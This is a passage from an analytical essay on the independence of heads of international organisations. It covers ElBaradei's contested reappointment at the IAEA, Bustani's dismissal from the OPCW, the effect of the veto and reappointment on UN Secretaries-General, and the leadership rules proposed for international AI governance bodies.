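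The Polish prediction that the agency would disintegrate was wrong. But Eklund's twenty years in office are poor evidence that a Director General can do the job despite a great power's lasting opposition, because the opposition to him ended within a few years.

### Mohamed ElBaradei and the United States, 2005

Mohamed ElBaradei, an Egyptian diplomat, became Director General of the IAEA in 1997, the first from a developing country. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, he reported that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived Iraqi nuclear weapons programme. American inspectors confirmed this after the war. On Iran, he reported many breaches of its obligations but would not recommend that the Board declare it in noncompliance, which would have sent the case to the Security Council. He argued that inspectors should report facts and leave that political judgment to governments.

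Late in the 2004 American presidential campaign, an Iraqi letter to the IAEA became public. It stated that more than 340 tons of high explosives, which the agency had monitored before the war, were missing. John Kerry repeatedly used the letter against his opponent, President George W. Bush.

The Bush administration officially objected to a third term for Mohamed ElBaradei because it considered two terms enough. It cited the "Geneva rule", a policy that the ten largest contributors to international organisations had adopted some years earlier. Secretary of State Colin Powell conceded that governments had ignored the rule more often than they had followed it. Eklund had served five terms and his successor, Hans Blix, four. In 1991 the Philippines had asked for the same two-term limit to loosen the West's hold on the post. If the Board had agreed to that request, the United States could have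 ended the tenure of ElBaradei, the first Director General from a developing country, without a fight.

Linzer (2004) reported in the Washington Post article *IAEA Leader's Phone Tapped* that the US administration had intercepted dozens of ElBaradei's phone calls with Iranian diplomats and was searching them for material to use against him. Three officials who had read the transcripts said they contained no evidence of wrongdoing. Some in the administration thought the calls showed him helping Iran through a diplomatic crisis, while others considered them ordinary diplomacy.

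Washington also had to persuade at least 11 other Board members to vote against ElBaradei, according to *ElBaradei Unopposed for Third Term* (Pomper, 2005). American diplomats looked for a rival who might win those votes. They approached or considered Japanese, South Korean and Brazilian candidates, though South Korea and Brazil were under IAEA investigation for suspect nuclear work. Their favourite was Alexander Downer, the Australian foreign minister, but he would not run against ElBaradei. Potential candidates wanted promises of support before coming forward, but governments would not promise support to undeclared candidates. When nominations closed on 31 December 2004, ElBaradei was the only candidate.

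One American policymaker told Linzer that "you can't beat somebody with nobody", but that the administration would try. It was isolated on the IAEA's Board, where it had no veto, and it lost. In the Security Council, a permanent member can use its veto to defeat a candidate without proposing another. In 1996 the United States alone blocked Boutros Boutros-Ghali without naming a replacement, and the other fourteen members had to find a successor Washington would accept.

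The United States formally announced its opposition in April 2005, and the Board put off its decision until June to avoid a confrontation, according to JURIST's *IAEA postpones decision on ElBaradei reappointment after US voices opposition* (2005). The delay gave American diplomats more time to find allies, but France and Germany, which were negotiating with Iran at the time, supported ElBaradei, as did many developing countries. Even Britain was reluctant to join the campaign. The United States paid about a quarter of the agency's budget, which Pomper had identified as a possible means of pressure, but RFE/RL reported in September that no other government on the Board had taken the American side.

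On 9 June ElBaradei met Condoleezza Rice, Powell's successor, in Washington, and the United States dropped its objection. Four days later the Board reappointed him by consensus (Pomper 2005, *ElBaradei Set to Win Third Term*). The General Conference approved the reappointment by acclamation in September.

According to a transcript published by the IAEA, when reporters asked ElBaradei whether he had made a deal, he said the Americans had joined the consensus because the overwhelming majority of the Board wanted him to stay. Dawn's *ElBaradei reappointed head of IAEA* (2005) quoted a Western diplomat as saying that Washington was supporting him in exchange for what it hoped would be a tougher line on Iran. Both accounts could be true. The administration had lost and had good reason to present its retreat as a bargain, while ElBaradei would have damaged his standing with Iran by admitting to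 a deal.

The campaign probably lost the United States some goodwill. John Wolf, who was the State Department's senior official for non-proliferation until June 2004, told Linzer that other governments saw such efforts as spiteful. He thought this had soured the atmosphere even where American concerns were legitimate.

### Deadlock without a veto

ElBaradei did not seek a fourth term, and the 2009 contest to succeed him showed that a two-thirds rule can also produce a stalemate. Yukiya Amano of Japan, whom Western governments generally supported, ran against Abdul Samad Minty of South Africa. PBS (2009) reported that Amano led in all six rounds of voting over two days in March, but that neither man reached two thirds. The Board adjourned and reopened nominations.

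Five candidates stood in the next contest. In a straw poll on 9 June, Amano received 20 votes, Minty 11 and Luis Echávarri of Spain 4, while the other two received none, according to the IAEA (2009). Amano still needed four more votes to win if every member voted. The Board's chair sent these figures to all member states, and the agency put them on its website. The Security Council has never done this with its own polls. Amano won when formal voting resumed on 2 July, five months before ElBaradei's term expired.

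It took around a dozen governments to block Amano, and he needed to win over only a few of them. In 2026, winning over a few more elected members would not help Grynspan while two permanent members oppose her.

In 2019, after Amano's death, Rafael Grossi of Argentina defeated Cornel Feruta of Romania by 24 votes to 10 (IAEA 2019). If two of Grossi's supporters had voted for Feruta instead, Grossi would have fallen short of the two-thirds majority he needed.

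### The removal of José Bustani, 2002

The OPCW's rules are even closer to Article 97. Under the treaty banning chemical weapons, the Conference of the States Parties appoints the Director-General "upon the recommendation of the Executive Council". Every member has a vote in the Conference. The Council has 41 members, none with a veto, and decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority of all its members. The Director-General serves a four-year term, renewable once.

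José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first Director-General in 1997. In May 2000, a year before his term was due to end, the Conference reappointed him by acclamation until May 2005, with US support. An American official told the Arms Control Association that his performance then steadily declined, and that the last straw was his attempt to remove his deputy, John Gee of Australia. From late January 2002, the United States worked with Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea to secure his departure, and at first asked Brazil to arrange it quietly.

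This did not work, and on 28 February the American representative asked Bustani to resign. In March the United States put a motion of no confidence to the Executive Council. The motion needed 28 votes and failed, with 17 members in favour, five against and 18 abstaining. Bustani still refused to resign. In remarks printed in Disarmament Diplomacy, he said his post "should be immune to political interference".

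The United States then asked for a special session of the Conference, and the required third of member states agreed. The American representative, Donald Mahley, accused Bustani of negligence, poor financial management, a lack of transparency and destroying staff morale. He also read out a document dated 5 April containing an offer to make an American the next deputy director if the session could be avoided. Mahley contrasted this with Bustani's declaration that he would give no special treatment to the countries that paid more than half the budget. In the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002), Bustani called Mahley's remarks slanderous.

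On 22 April 2002 the OPCW Conference dismissed Bustani with immediate effect by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Disarmament Diplomacy's *OPWC Searches For New Director-General after Bustani Dismissal* (2002) lists the seven opponents as Belarus, Brazil, China, Cuba, Iran, Mexico and Russia.

The way the two bodies counted abstentions largely decided the outcome. In the Council, the motion needed two thirds of all the members, so an abstention had the same effect as a vote against. In the Conference, only votes for and against counted, so 48 votes were enough even though 98 governments took part. A government that disliked the campaign but did not want to quarrel with Washington could abstain both times, helping to save Bustani in March and to remove him in April.

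Bustani, by contrast, maintained that the Conference had bowed to political pressure and that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. Linzer reported in 2004 that Bustani had angered the Bush administration by trying to involve the OPCW in the search for suspected chemical weapons in Iraq, which Washington was preparing to confront. This would explain why complaints about his management became urgent in early 2002, even if they were genuine. A funding threat would also explain the abstentions. The OPCW depended heavily on American money, so members who thought the charges weak might still have feared for the organisation.

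### What the tribunal ruled

Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which hears disputes between many international organisations and their staff. The OPCW replied that its Director-General was not a staff member and that his dismissal was a political decision, which no tribunal could review. It added that members had reappointed him in 2000 only because there was no other candidate. Bustani answered that a year would have been ample time to find one, since the members had replaced him in two months.

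The Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003, rejected the objections. It held that Bustani, as head of the secretariat, was its highest official and had the same right to a hearing as his staff. It also held that ending an official's term early was an administrative act even if governments did it for political reasons. The OPCW's internal appeals procedure could not apply, because a dismissed head could hardly appeal to a body set up under his own authority and then wait for his successor to decide.

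The judges accepted that the Conference had met lawfully and had broad powers. But they found its stated reason for dismissing Bustani, a "lack of confidence in the present Director-General", extremely vague, and he had not been able to defend himself before an impartial body. They called the independence of international civil servants "an essential guarantee" for the organisations as well as for the officials. A fixed term helps protect this independence. If the governments that appoint an agency's head could also dismiss him at will, he would be exposed to pressure and political change. The tribunal did not rule out removal for grave misconduct, provided that the accused could answer the charges in a fair procedure.

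The tribunal set the dismissal aside. Bustani had not asked for his job back, so he received his salary up to May 2005, minus anything the OPCW had already paid him on leaving. He also received €50,000 for moral injury. He had claimed a million euros, which he promised to give to the OPCW's programme of technical help for developing countries.

The tribunal did not rule on the alleged funding threat, because it had already found the dismissal unlawful on other grounds. It noted that the Conference had "felt bound" to act at the insistent request of the United States.

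The judgment states a clear principle but is a weak deterrent. It came fifteen months after the vote, when a successor was already in office. The compensation came out of the OPCW's budget, so all the members shared the cost of a dismissal that one of them had organised. A government willing to accept that outcome can still remove an agency's head. The ruling also protects a Director-General only until the end of the term, and governments can still refuse a renewal for any reason or none.

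### Influence without a veto

A veto would have changed the result in all three disputes.

| Decision | Permanent members opposed | What happened | With a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eklund's appointment, 1961 | Soviet Union | Appointed | Blocked |
| Bustani's dismissal, 2002 | China, Russia | Dismissed | Kept in office |
| ElBaradei's third term, 2005 | United States, until June | Reappointed | Probably blocked |

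In 1961 and 2005 a veto would have worked against the candidate most members wanted. In 2002 a veto that covered dismissals as well as appointments would have protected an official whom a great power was trying to remove. Governments would have bargained differently from the start if a veto had been in force, so the last column shows only who could have stopped each decision. Still, the Bustani case shows that states remain unequal when none of them has a veto. China and Russia lacked a means of defence they could have used, while the richest member kept its money and diplomatic reach.

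The United States used much the same methods against Bustani and ElBaradei, but removed only Bustani. One reason is that far more was at stake in the IAEA. Linzer attributed the lack of fallout from Bustani's removal in 2002 to the OPCW's low profile and its members' wish to stay out of the growing dispute over Iraq. By 2005 the United States had invaded Iraq, ElBaradei had been right about Iraq's nuclear programme, and European governments needed an inspector whom Iran would admit. The voting rules also mattered. Washington could remove Bustani as long as most of the governments that disagreed did not vote against his removal. This was much easier to arrange than stopping ElBaradei, which required other governments to vote against a popular official, and none would.

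Influence over what an agency does may also matter more than influence over who heads it. The Soviet Union lost the vote on Eklund but then, for much of his tenure, settled the hardest questions with the United States while he only observed. ElBaradei won his vote, but while seeking it he knew that American officials were displeased with his reports on Iran, and he probably assumed they were listening to his calls.

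### Rafael Grossi, inspector and candidate

Grossi's candidacy for Secretary-General gave the UN veto an indirect influence on the IAEA. His second term at the agency runs until 2 December 2027, according to NTI, a nuclear security research organisation. Unlike Grynspan, he did not take leave while he ran for the UN post.

No single government could have blocked the IAEA Director General's appointment, but any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto his candidacy for Secretary-General. All five have strong views on the nuclear disputes his inspectors report on, and a finding on Iran that pleased the United States might offend Russia or China, or vice versa. Under the IAEA Statute, the Director General must "refrain from any action which might reflect on" his position as an official, but the Statute does not mention running for another post. In 1945 the Preparatory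 Commission warned about officials who depended on governments for their future careers, and a Director General who is running for Secretary-General depends on the permanent members in this way.

There are reasonable arguments for Grossi staying in his post during the race. It had lasted more than a year by December 2026, and a deputy would have had to run the inspections throughout without the authority of an appointed head. Grossi also had a job to return to if he lost, which made him less dependent on winning. ElBaradei said in 2005 that inspectors gather the facts and the Board draws the conclusions. If so, the Director General has limited room to do anyone a favour.

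A Director General still has meaningful discretion, however, over how to phrase judgments and when to publish them. The quarrel over ElBaradei, for example, was largely about whether he would say that Iran's breaches amounted to noncompliance. Outsiders could not tell whether a Director General's hopes of another job had affected such choices. Even if they had no effect, a government under inspection could dismiss an unwelcome report as campaigning. Taking leave from the day of nomination would have removed that excuse, but it would have meant a long absence.

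Grossi's poll results do not settle the matter. Three permanent members discouraged him on 30 November, which shows that he had not satisfied all five but does not show why. He may have refused to court them, or it may be that no report on these disputes could have pleased them all.

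## What the veto does to a Secretary-General's independence

The veto can affect a Secretary-General's independence in three ways. First, the permanent members keep out people they dislike, and others decide not to stand. Second, a Secretary-General who wants to be reappointed has a reason not to offend any of the five during the first term. Third, the approval of all five helps the officeholder, who can deal with each of them and is not the choice of any single bloc.

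Research is of limited help in weighing these effects. Hall and Woods (2017), in *Theorizing the role of executive heads in international organizations*, write that scholars of international relations long neglected the leaders of these organizations, although empirical studies suggest that it matters who is in charge. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the UN's nine Secretaries-General. The best outside comparison is a European court whose judges lost the chance of a second term in 2010.

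### Screening

According to Security Council Report's *Selecting the UN Secretary-General* (2015), the veto had until then been the defining feature of every selection of a new Secretary-General except those of U Thant and Boutros Boutros-Ghali. The international lawyers Chesterman and Franck argue in *Resolving the Contradictions of the Office* (2006) that the process is "geared to choosing the weakest rather than the strongest candidate". They also see some evidence that the uncertainty of the selection and the limited powers of the office deter well-known people. Buitelaar writes in *The challenges of the UN Secretary-General's appointment process* (2016), a briefing for the 1 for 7 Billion campaign, that a reputation for assertiveness or independence was usually a reason to drop someone from the shortlist. Condoleezza Rice's doubts in 2006 about having a strong Secretary-General suggest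 that this attitude outlived the Cold War.

The permanent members have mostly objected to candidates' loyalties and policies. The Soviet Union vetoed Lester Pearson, the foreign minister of a NATO country, in 1953. France disliked Carlos Romulo's views on its colonies, and China opposed Kurt Waldheim in 1981 because it wanted someone from the Third World. The veto therefore favours candidates who have offended none of the five. Weak candidates pass easily, but so do skilled diplomats such as Javier Pérez de Cuéllar. The veto works against anyone who has publicly taken sides in a major dispute, as many capable politicians have. Pearson, for example, later won the Nobel Peace Prize for proposing the UN force for Suez.

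A government can also accept a candidate it knows very little about. The Global Observatory retells Brian Urquhart's story of the 1946 Assembly meeting where Edward Stettinius, an American delegate, had to ask Urquhart which man was Trygve Lie. Stettinius then went to the podium, mispronounced the name and called Lie his "great friend".

Chesterman and Franck cite Urquhart's observation that the Secretaries-General who achieved most were those who most exceeded expectations. If so, the permanent members are not very good at predicting who will be independent, which limits the harm that screening does. Nobody can measure the rest of the harm, because the vetoed candidates Pearson, Max Jakobson and Salim Ahmed Salim never served, and nobody knows who else decided not to seek the post.

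Ian Martin, a former head of UN missions in Nepal and Libya, wants the selection to produce a leader respected around the world (Martin, 2026, in *The Veto and the Selection of the UN Secretary-General*). The veto tests only whether five governments can tolerate the candidate. In 2026, two of them held up Rebeca Grynspan's candidacy even though eleven Council members supported her.

### Backing

The best argument for the veto comes from Lie's last years as Secretary-General. The General Assembly's majority kept him in office in 1950, but it could not make the Soviet Union talk to him, and he lost much of his usefulness as a mediator in the Korean War.

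Some of the people who most want a stronger Secretary-General accept part of this argument. *Wanted*, an opinion piece by Brahimi and Robinson for The Elders, called for a Secretary-General who is truly independent and can also work effectively with the big powers. Ban Ki-moon told the Council in December 2025 that a Secretary-General's credibility is not enough without the power to act, and asked governments to give his successor stronger political support.

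Unanimity also makes it harder for one great power to take over the post. *Mediating power*, a study of the heads of 69 international bureaucracies between 1970 and 2017, found that powerful countries were better able to get their own nationals into these jobs. But no citizen of a permanent member has ever been Secretary-General. Convention excludes them, and vetoes probably would anyway, since China or Russia could block an American candidate and the United States could block a Chinese or Russian one.

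The veto protects independence less well when one power strongly favours a candidate who is not its own national. Buitelaar writes that Kofi Annan had to persuade other governments that he was independent of Washington, and persuade Washington that its support did not oblige him to support it in return. Buitelaar thinks such a candidate may even assert his independence more forcefully than a compromise candidate would, to escape the suspicion that he serves his backer. All five permanent members eventually accepted Annan, but he was still seen as the American choice.

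Chesterman and Franck criticize the process but doubt that an open election in the Assembly would be better. They fear that a contest among the UN's members, then numbering 191, might produce "191 vetoes instead of five", or a Secretary-General whom a significant group of states openly opposed. The first fear seems exaggerated, because no single state could block a candidate under majority rule. The second is more serious, because if the opposing states included a permanent member, the winner could end up in Lie's position.

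The veto guarantees only that the permanent members accept a person on the day of the vote. The Soviet Union accepted both Lie and Dag Hammarskjöld and later refused to recognise either. Accepting a Secretary-General also does not commit a government to supporting their work. The Council twice recommended António Guterres by acclamation. According to World Politics Review's *A Bold Second-Term Agenda Is Still Guterres' Best Bet*, he promised a "surge of diplomacy" but then found many governments and rebel groups unresponsive, while the Council remained divided. By 2026 he was calling the Council "practically paralysed", The Irish Times (2026) reported.

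The need for great-power backing is therefore a good reason to require every great power's consent at the start of a term, but a weaker reason to allow a second veto five years later. A Secretary-General who has lost one power's confidence may be less useful, but the prospect of a second vote also affects his behavior during the first five years.

### The risk of one controversial act

An example shows why the number of states with a veto matters. Suppose a Secretary-General is considering a controversial act, such as publishing a critical report. The act has an independent 10 per cent chance of alienating each state. Alienated states vote against reappointment, and all others vote in favour.

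If an act by the Secretary-General has an independent 10 per cent chance of turning each Security Council member against them, the risk of losing the job depends on how many members hold a veto. With five veto holders, all five must remain content. The chance of that is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so the risk is 41 per cent. With two veto holders, the risk is 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent. If nobody has a veto and nine of fifteen votes are enough, the Secretary-General loses the job only if at least seven members turn against them, which has a chance of about 0.03 per cent, or one in 3,200.

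Allies tend to take offence at the same things, and elected members may follow a powerful friend, so states do not react to a Secretary-General independently. The permanent members' alignments also shift. Security Council Report notes that China, Russia and the United States have at times expressed similar positions lately, while Washington has moved away from Britain and France. On the selection, the five have been uniting against the other members' demands, according to Envoy's *The UN Has 193 Members. Five May Choose Its Next Leader*.

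The next table keeps the 10 per cent chance for each state but changes how the reactions are linked.

| Rule | States react independently | All states react alike | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five veto holders | 41% | 10% | 50% |
| Two veto holders | 19% | 10% | 20% |
| Nine of fifteen votes, no veto | 0.03% | 10% | 21% |

If all the states react alike, the voting rule makes no difference. With vetoes, the risk is greatest when no two veto holders ever take offence at the same act, because the risks of offending each one then add up. A war in which the permanent members support opposite sides comes close to this, since almost anything the Secretary-General does will offend one of them. Without vetoes, the risk is greatest when states take offence in blocs of exactly seven. On average 1.5 of the fifteen states are alienated, so this can happen at most 1.5 ÷ 7, or 21 per cent, of the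 time.

Majority rule is therefore less safe than the case for independence implies, because it offers little protection against an organised bloc. But a Secretary-General who depends on five separate vetoes still takes the greatest risk when the great powers disagree, which is also when the UN most needs someone to act between them.

The veto looks less dangerous in the historical record than in the illustration. All nine Secretaries-General were considered for a second term, and a permanent member blocked only two of them, Lie and Boutros-Ghali. All nine had taken many controversial decisions by then, so a 41 per cent risk from each one would have ended most of their careers. Permanent members may forgive a good deal, as Britain and France did after Suez, or most Secretaries-General may have avoided the acts that would have lost them the job. It is impossible to tell which from the number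 of vetoes, because a Secretary-General who is deterred from acting gives permanent members no reason to use one.

### Ban and Guterres before and after reappointment

Pérez de Cuéllar argued in a 1986 lecture at Oxford that anyone who seeks appointment or reappointment will inevitably make promises that restrict his independence. U Thant's experience in 1966 supports this, because he was ready to leave and could therefore set a condition for staying. He had said that he did not want another term and had compared himself to a "glorified clerk". By Buitelaar's account, he agreed to stay only when the Council promised to formally accept the Secretary-General's role in peacekeeping.

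If the wish for reappointment makes Secretaries-General cautious, they should become bolder in their second term. Ban Ki-moon partly fits this pattern. Buitelaar writes that he avoided most controversial issues in his early years and mostly went along with the permanent members, but later spoke out more on issues such as Syria and climate change. Growing experience and confidence could also explain the change. Ban later argued that a single term would free the officeholder from the "subtle tyranny of reappointment" (Massoud (2025), in *Ban Ki-moon calls for single seven-year term for next UN chief*). He had experienced that pressure himself, but the argument also gives him a flattering explanation for his own caution.

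Ban Ki-moon's most criticised retreat came near the end of his second term. In June 2016 his annual report on children and armed conflict listed the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen among the forces that kill and maim children. Saudi Arabia and its allies protested, and within days Ban removed the coalition from the list pending a review. He said that governments might otherwise have withdrawn money from UN programmes, which would have harmed millions of other children. Saudi Arabia denied making threats.

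A wish for reappointment cannot explain this decision, because Ban had six months left and was not seeking a third term. Saudi Arabia has no veto, although the United States and Britain supported its campaign. The UN depends on voluntary contributions, so a rich government could put pressure on him, and it could have done the same to a Secretary-General chosen by a majority vote of the Assembly.

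Human Rights Watch (2021) described Guterres's first term as one of public silence about abuses by China, Russia, the United States and their allies. It contrasted this with his recent willingness to denounce abuses in Myanmar and Belarus, neither of which has a veto. It also complained that he had declined to open an inquiry into the Saudi government's murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Its director, Kenneth Roth, urged him to speak more freely now that he had been re-elected.

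This pattern is consistent with Guterres fearing a veto, but it has other explanations. The United States and China were also the UN's two largest contributors. Saudi Arabia could not veto him, and Human Rights Watch credited him with strong statements on Israel and Palestine, a subject on which he could easily have annoyed Washington. As a campaigning group, it also tends to judge a Secretary-General by public criticism and may give too little credit to private diplomacy. World Politics Review reported that diplomats considered Guterres instinctively cautious, and that he thought strong statements on human rights often had no real effect. He might therefore have kept quiet under any voting rule.

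Guterres confronted permanent members in his second term. He said that Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 violated the Charter. In December 2023 he invoked Article 99 for the first time in his tenure, to press the Council to act on Gaza, and the United States vetoed the ceasefire resolution that followed. In January 2026, at the start of his last year, he told reporters that global problems "will not be solved by one power calling the shots", Al-Monitor (2026) reported. He said the same of two powers dividing the world into spheres of influence. At the same press conference, according to DW, he said that some of those who call the UN ineffective also oppose reforming the Security Council.

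But Guterres did not become bolder in every respect. According to The Irish Times, some current and former officials criticise him and the UN for keeping a lower profile in war zones after his reappointment. In *After a decade, the UN's Antonio Guterres' legacy will be mixed*, Adams (2026) finds him noticeably low-key compared with some of his predecessors. Politis' *A Ferrari Driven Like a Fiat 500* reports that others see this caution as a practical attempt to keep the UN working in a divided world.

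Too much else changed between Guterres's two terms to isolate the effect of reappointment. Donald Trump was president for about four of the five years of Guterres's first term, and Devex points out that Guterres announced his bid for a second just over a week before Joe Biden took office. A friendlier American administration would have made it easier for him to speak out even if he had still needed its vote. Russia's invasion of Ukraine was also a more flagrant breach of the Charter than anything a permanent member had done in his first term, and most of the Assembly condemned it, so he was not alone in criticising Moscow.

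The record is consistent with reappointment having some effect on behaviour, probably a larger one for cautious people, but it doesn't prove one. Among the earlier cases, Annan called the Iraq war illegal only in his second term, but Hammarskjöld and Pérez de Cuéllar both took risks in their first. Lie and Boutros-Ghali never had a normal second term. That leaves seven people to compare before and after reappointment, all of whom also gained experience, grew older and faced different wars.

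### What judges did without a second term

The European Court of Human Rights provides a better test. Each member state has one judge, who automatically sits on cases involving that state. Until 2010 judges could serve more than one term, so those who wanted to stay had a reason to please their own government. A reform then made terms non-renewable, even for judges already on the court, and their tendency to favour the states that had nominated them fell significantly. Because these judges were chosen before the reform, researchers could separate the effect of losing the chance of reappointment from the effect of governments choosing different people.

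Both the judges' votes and their reasoning changed after the reform. In *Judicial independence and impartiality*, Molbæk-Steensig and Quemy (2023) studied the separate opinions that judges may attach to a judgment. They found that after the reform, judges wrote more of these opinions, criticised their appointing states more often and defended them less. Judges were also more likely to treat a violation as a systemic problem and to advise their states on how to improve.

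This is the strongest evidence that reappointment affects how international officials behave, but a Secretary-General's job differs from a judge's in two ways. A judge needed the goodwill of one government, while a Secretary-General must avoid a veto from any of five, so removing reappointment might free a Secretary-General even more. But it might also free a Secretary-General less, because a judge can rule against a government and move on to the next case, while a Secretary-General who criticises a government may need its troops or money the following week, whether or not another term is possible.

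### A single seven-year term

The most common proposal for reducing this pressure is a single seven-year term. *Proposals for an Improved Secretary General Selection Process* (Urquhart and Childers, 1996) recommended that the Assembly adopt it, along with a better method of finding candidates. The paper said that small universities searched more systematically for a president than the UN did for a Secretary-General. It added that a single term would let governments discuss the selection without embarrassing an incumbent who might want to stay.

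The proposal has come close to adoption at least once. Security Council Report recounts that a UN working group on reform initially strongly supported limiting any Secretary-General to seven years. The American campaign against Boutros-Ghali then made the subject too controversial, and the group left it out of its 1996 recommendations. A year later, the group agreed only that governments should consider the length of the term, including the option of a single term, before the next appointment.

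According to a United Nations University commentary on the 2015 reforms, limiting the Secretary-General to a single term would be the most important step towards independence from the permanent members, who fought it "tooth and nail" for this reason. Their resistance suggests that they value the power to refuse a second term, but they also opposed many other changes that year, some of which had little to do with independence.

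Neither the Charter nor resolution 11(I) prevents limiting a Secretary-General to a single term, but the permanent members would have to agree, since the Council now writes the dates of each term into its recommendation. Chesterman and Franck suggest that a candidate could avoid the need for that agreement by announcing before taking office that he or she will not accept a second term. But the promise would not be binding. Boutros-Ghali told the Americans that he would serve only once and then fought for reappointment, and Thant also changed his mind. A permanent member could reasonably expect the next Secretary-General to do the same, and so continue to apply pressure.

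A binding single term would leave the veto over the first appointment in place. Every permanent member would still have to accept the new Secretary-General, so most of the benefit of backing would remain, while nobody could use the prospect of a second term as a reward or a threat. That is a strong argument for the proposal, but several other sources of pressure would remain:

- **Money.** Ban's retreat over Yemen happened when he had no further term to lose. Global Issues' *A Single Seven Year Term for the UN Secretary General* (2020) describes the idea of financing the UN through a global tax, so that large contributors could not withhold their dues to apply pressure. When a UN think tank mentioned such a tax, Washington reacted so angrily that UN officials immediately disowned the idea.
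- **Later jobs.** Stiansen, in *Institutional Reform and Judicial Behaviour in the European Court of Human Rights*, notes that governments may reward loyal judges with other prestigious posts. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Reinforcement of the independence of the European Court of Human Rights* (2014) also warned that non-renewable terms may not have ended governments' leverage over judges. This matters less for Secretaries-General who retire afterwards, but Waldheim became president of Austria, and Ban considered running for president of South Korea.
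- **Access.** A permanent member can still refuse to deal with the Secretary-General, as the Soviet Union did with Lie.
- **Promises made to win the job.** Candidates can offer senior UN posts in exchange for support. Speakers in the debate described in 1 for 7 Billion's *UN Debates Further Reform of the Secretary-General Selection Process* argued that a single term would ease the pressure on such appointments. It would do so later in the term, but a candidate would have as much reason as before to make a deal at the start. The campaign asked all the official candidates to reject the practice.

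### The accountability objection

Opponents can argue that a single term weakens accountability. The Charter provides no way to remove a Secretary-General, so governments can formally get rid of a bad one only by refusing a second term. A seven-year term would keep an incompetent or partisan Secretary-General in office two years longer than the current term does. Lie's last two years show how much harm a broken relationship with one power can do, even when most governments think that power is wrong.

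Reappointment can also reward good work. Hermansen and Naurin argue that governments consider how effective an international judge is as well as whether they like the judge's views, because they want someone who can persuade colleagues and move the court in the direction they prefer. By the same reasoning, a permanent member might support a capable Secretary-General who sometimes annoys it. The Council's unanimous reappointment of Hammarskjöld in 1957 suggests that this can happen.

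The objection is sound, but the present system makes a Secretary-General accountable to each of five governments separately. Boutros-Ghali had the support of fourteen Council members in 1996 and still did not get a second term. A vote by the whole membership on a Secretary-General's record would provide fuller accountability. The UN came closest to this in 1950, when the Assembly voted to keep Lie in office despite the Soviet veto.

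Governments would also keep other controls. Chesterman and Franck describe how Secretaries-General must defer to an Assembly budget committee even on minor decisions about money and staff. In their view, governments have held Secretaries-General to account without giving them enough authority over the things they answer for. But a single term would provide no way to remove someone for serious misconduct. One solution, suggested by the judgment in José Bustani's case, is to allow dismissal only on specific charges and after a fair hearing. Governments would have to write the grounds narrowly, or a majority under pressure could use dismissal as the United States and its allies did against Bustani.

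Buitelaar, who favours a single term, also warns that open campaigning encourages candidates to be as uncontroversial as possible and to make promises to the permanent members. A longer term might strengthen that tendency, because a permanent member that could not reconsider its choice until seven years had passed, instead of five, would have more reason to block anyone it was unsure about. This stricter screening could offset some of the independence that a longer single term would give a Secretary-General in office.

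Single seven-year terms would also require the Council to choose new people more often. Over seventy years, it would make ten first-time selections, compared with seven if every Secretary-General served two five-year terms. Reappointments have usually been quick, while first-time selections have repeatedly ended in deadlock, so the change would mean less pressure on the person in office but more frequent fights over who comes next.

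## Choosing the director of an international AI agency

Changing how the UN chooses its Secretary-General depends largely on the permanent members, but the founders of a new agency could start with different rules. Some researchers want an agency that would limit how developers train the most advanced AI systems and check that they comply. Governments have recently created two international bodies for AI, but neither has that job.

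### A UN panel without a director

In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members write an annual report on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. The report must not prescribe policies or cover military uses.

The panel has no director. Under the UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 people, whom the Assembly appoints for three years. The members elect two Co-Chairs from among themselves, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The resolution does not specify whether members or Co-Chairs can serve again, or who could remove them.

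The United States asked for a recorded vote on the first 40 members of the UN's artificial intelligence panel, which its delegate called a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that the Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against them. The United States could have vetoed the appointments in the Security Council, but no country has a veto in the General Assembly.

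### China's organisation in Shanghai

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement that founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. Eight more joined soon afterwards. Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa are members, but the United States, Britain and France are not.

WAICO's Council makes decisions and its Secretariat carries them out. The organisation was still settling its leadership in August, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), an article by SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' account of the signing, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), does not name a head either.

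WAICO's priorities are to help developing countries use AI, match AI suppliers with buyers and support the UN's work. Its head will therefore have far fewer reasons to quarrel with governments than a chief inspector would. China may not need a formal veto over who leads WAICO, because it proposed and hosts the organisation.

### A draft treaty with two vetoes

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that warns of human extinction from AI, has published a draft treaty for an agency with real powers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people at every mental task until researchers know how to do so safely, which could take decades.

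An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the coalition. Under it, a technical body headed by a Director-General would track AI chips and monitor how their owners use them. The Council would appoint the Director-General for four years, renewable once, and could recall him or her. All the Council's active decisions would require consensus, so each government could veto an appointment. The same rule would presumably apply to a renewal, though the article on these bodies does not specify this. It also includes no provision for a deputy or for a vacancy in the post.

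A consensus rule would protect the director in mid-term, because neither government could recall the director alone. It would have protected José Bustani at the OPCW in the same way. But when the four-year term ended, either government could end the director's tenure by withholding its consent.

The two governments would also control most of what the technical body does. Either could overrule its decisions, and the Council would have to approve any short-notice inspection of a suspected site and any official declaration of a violation. In an emergency the director could change some limits alone, including the permitted scale of training, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it.

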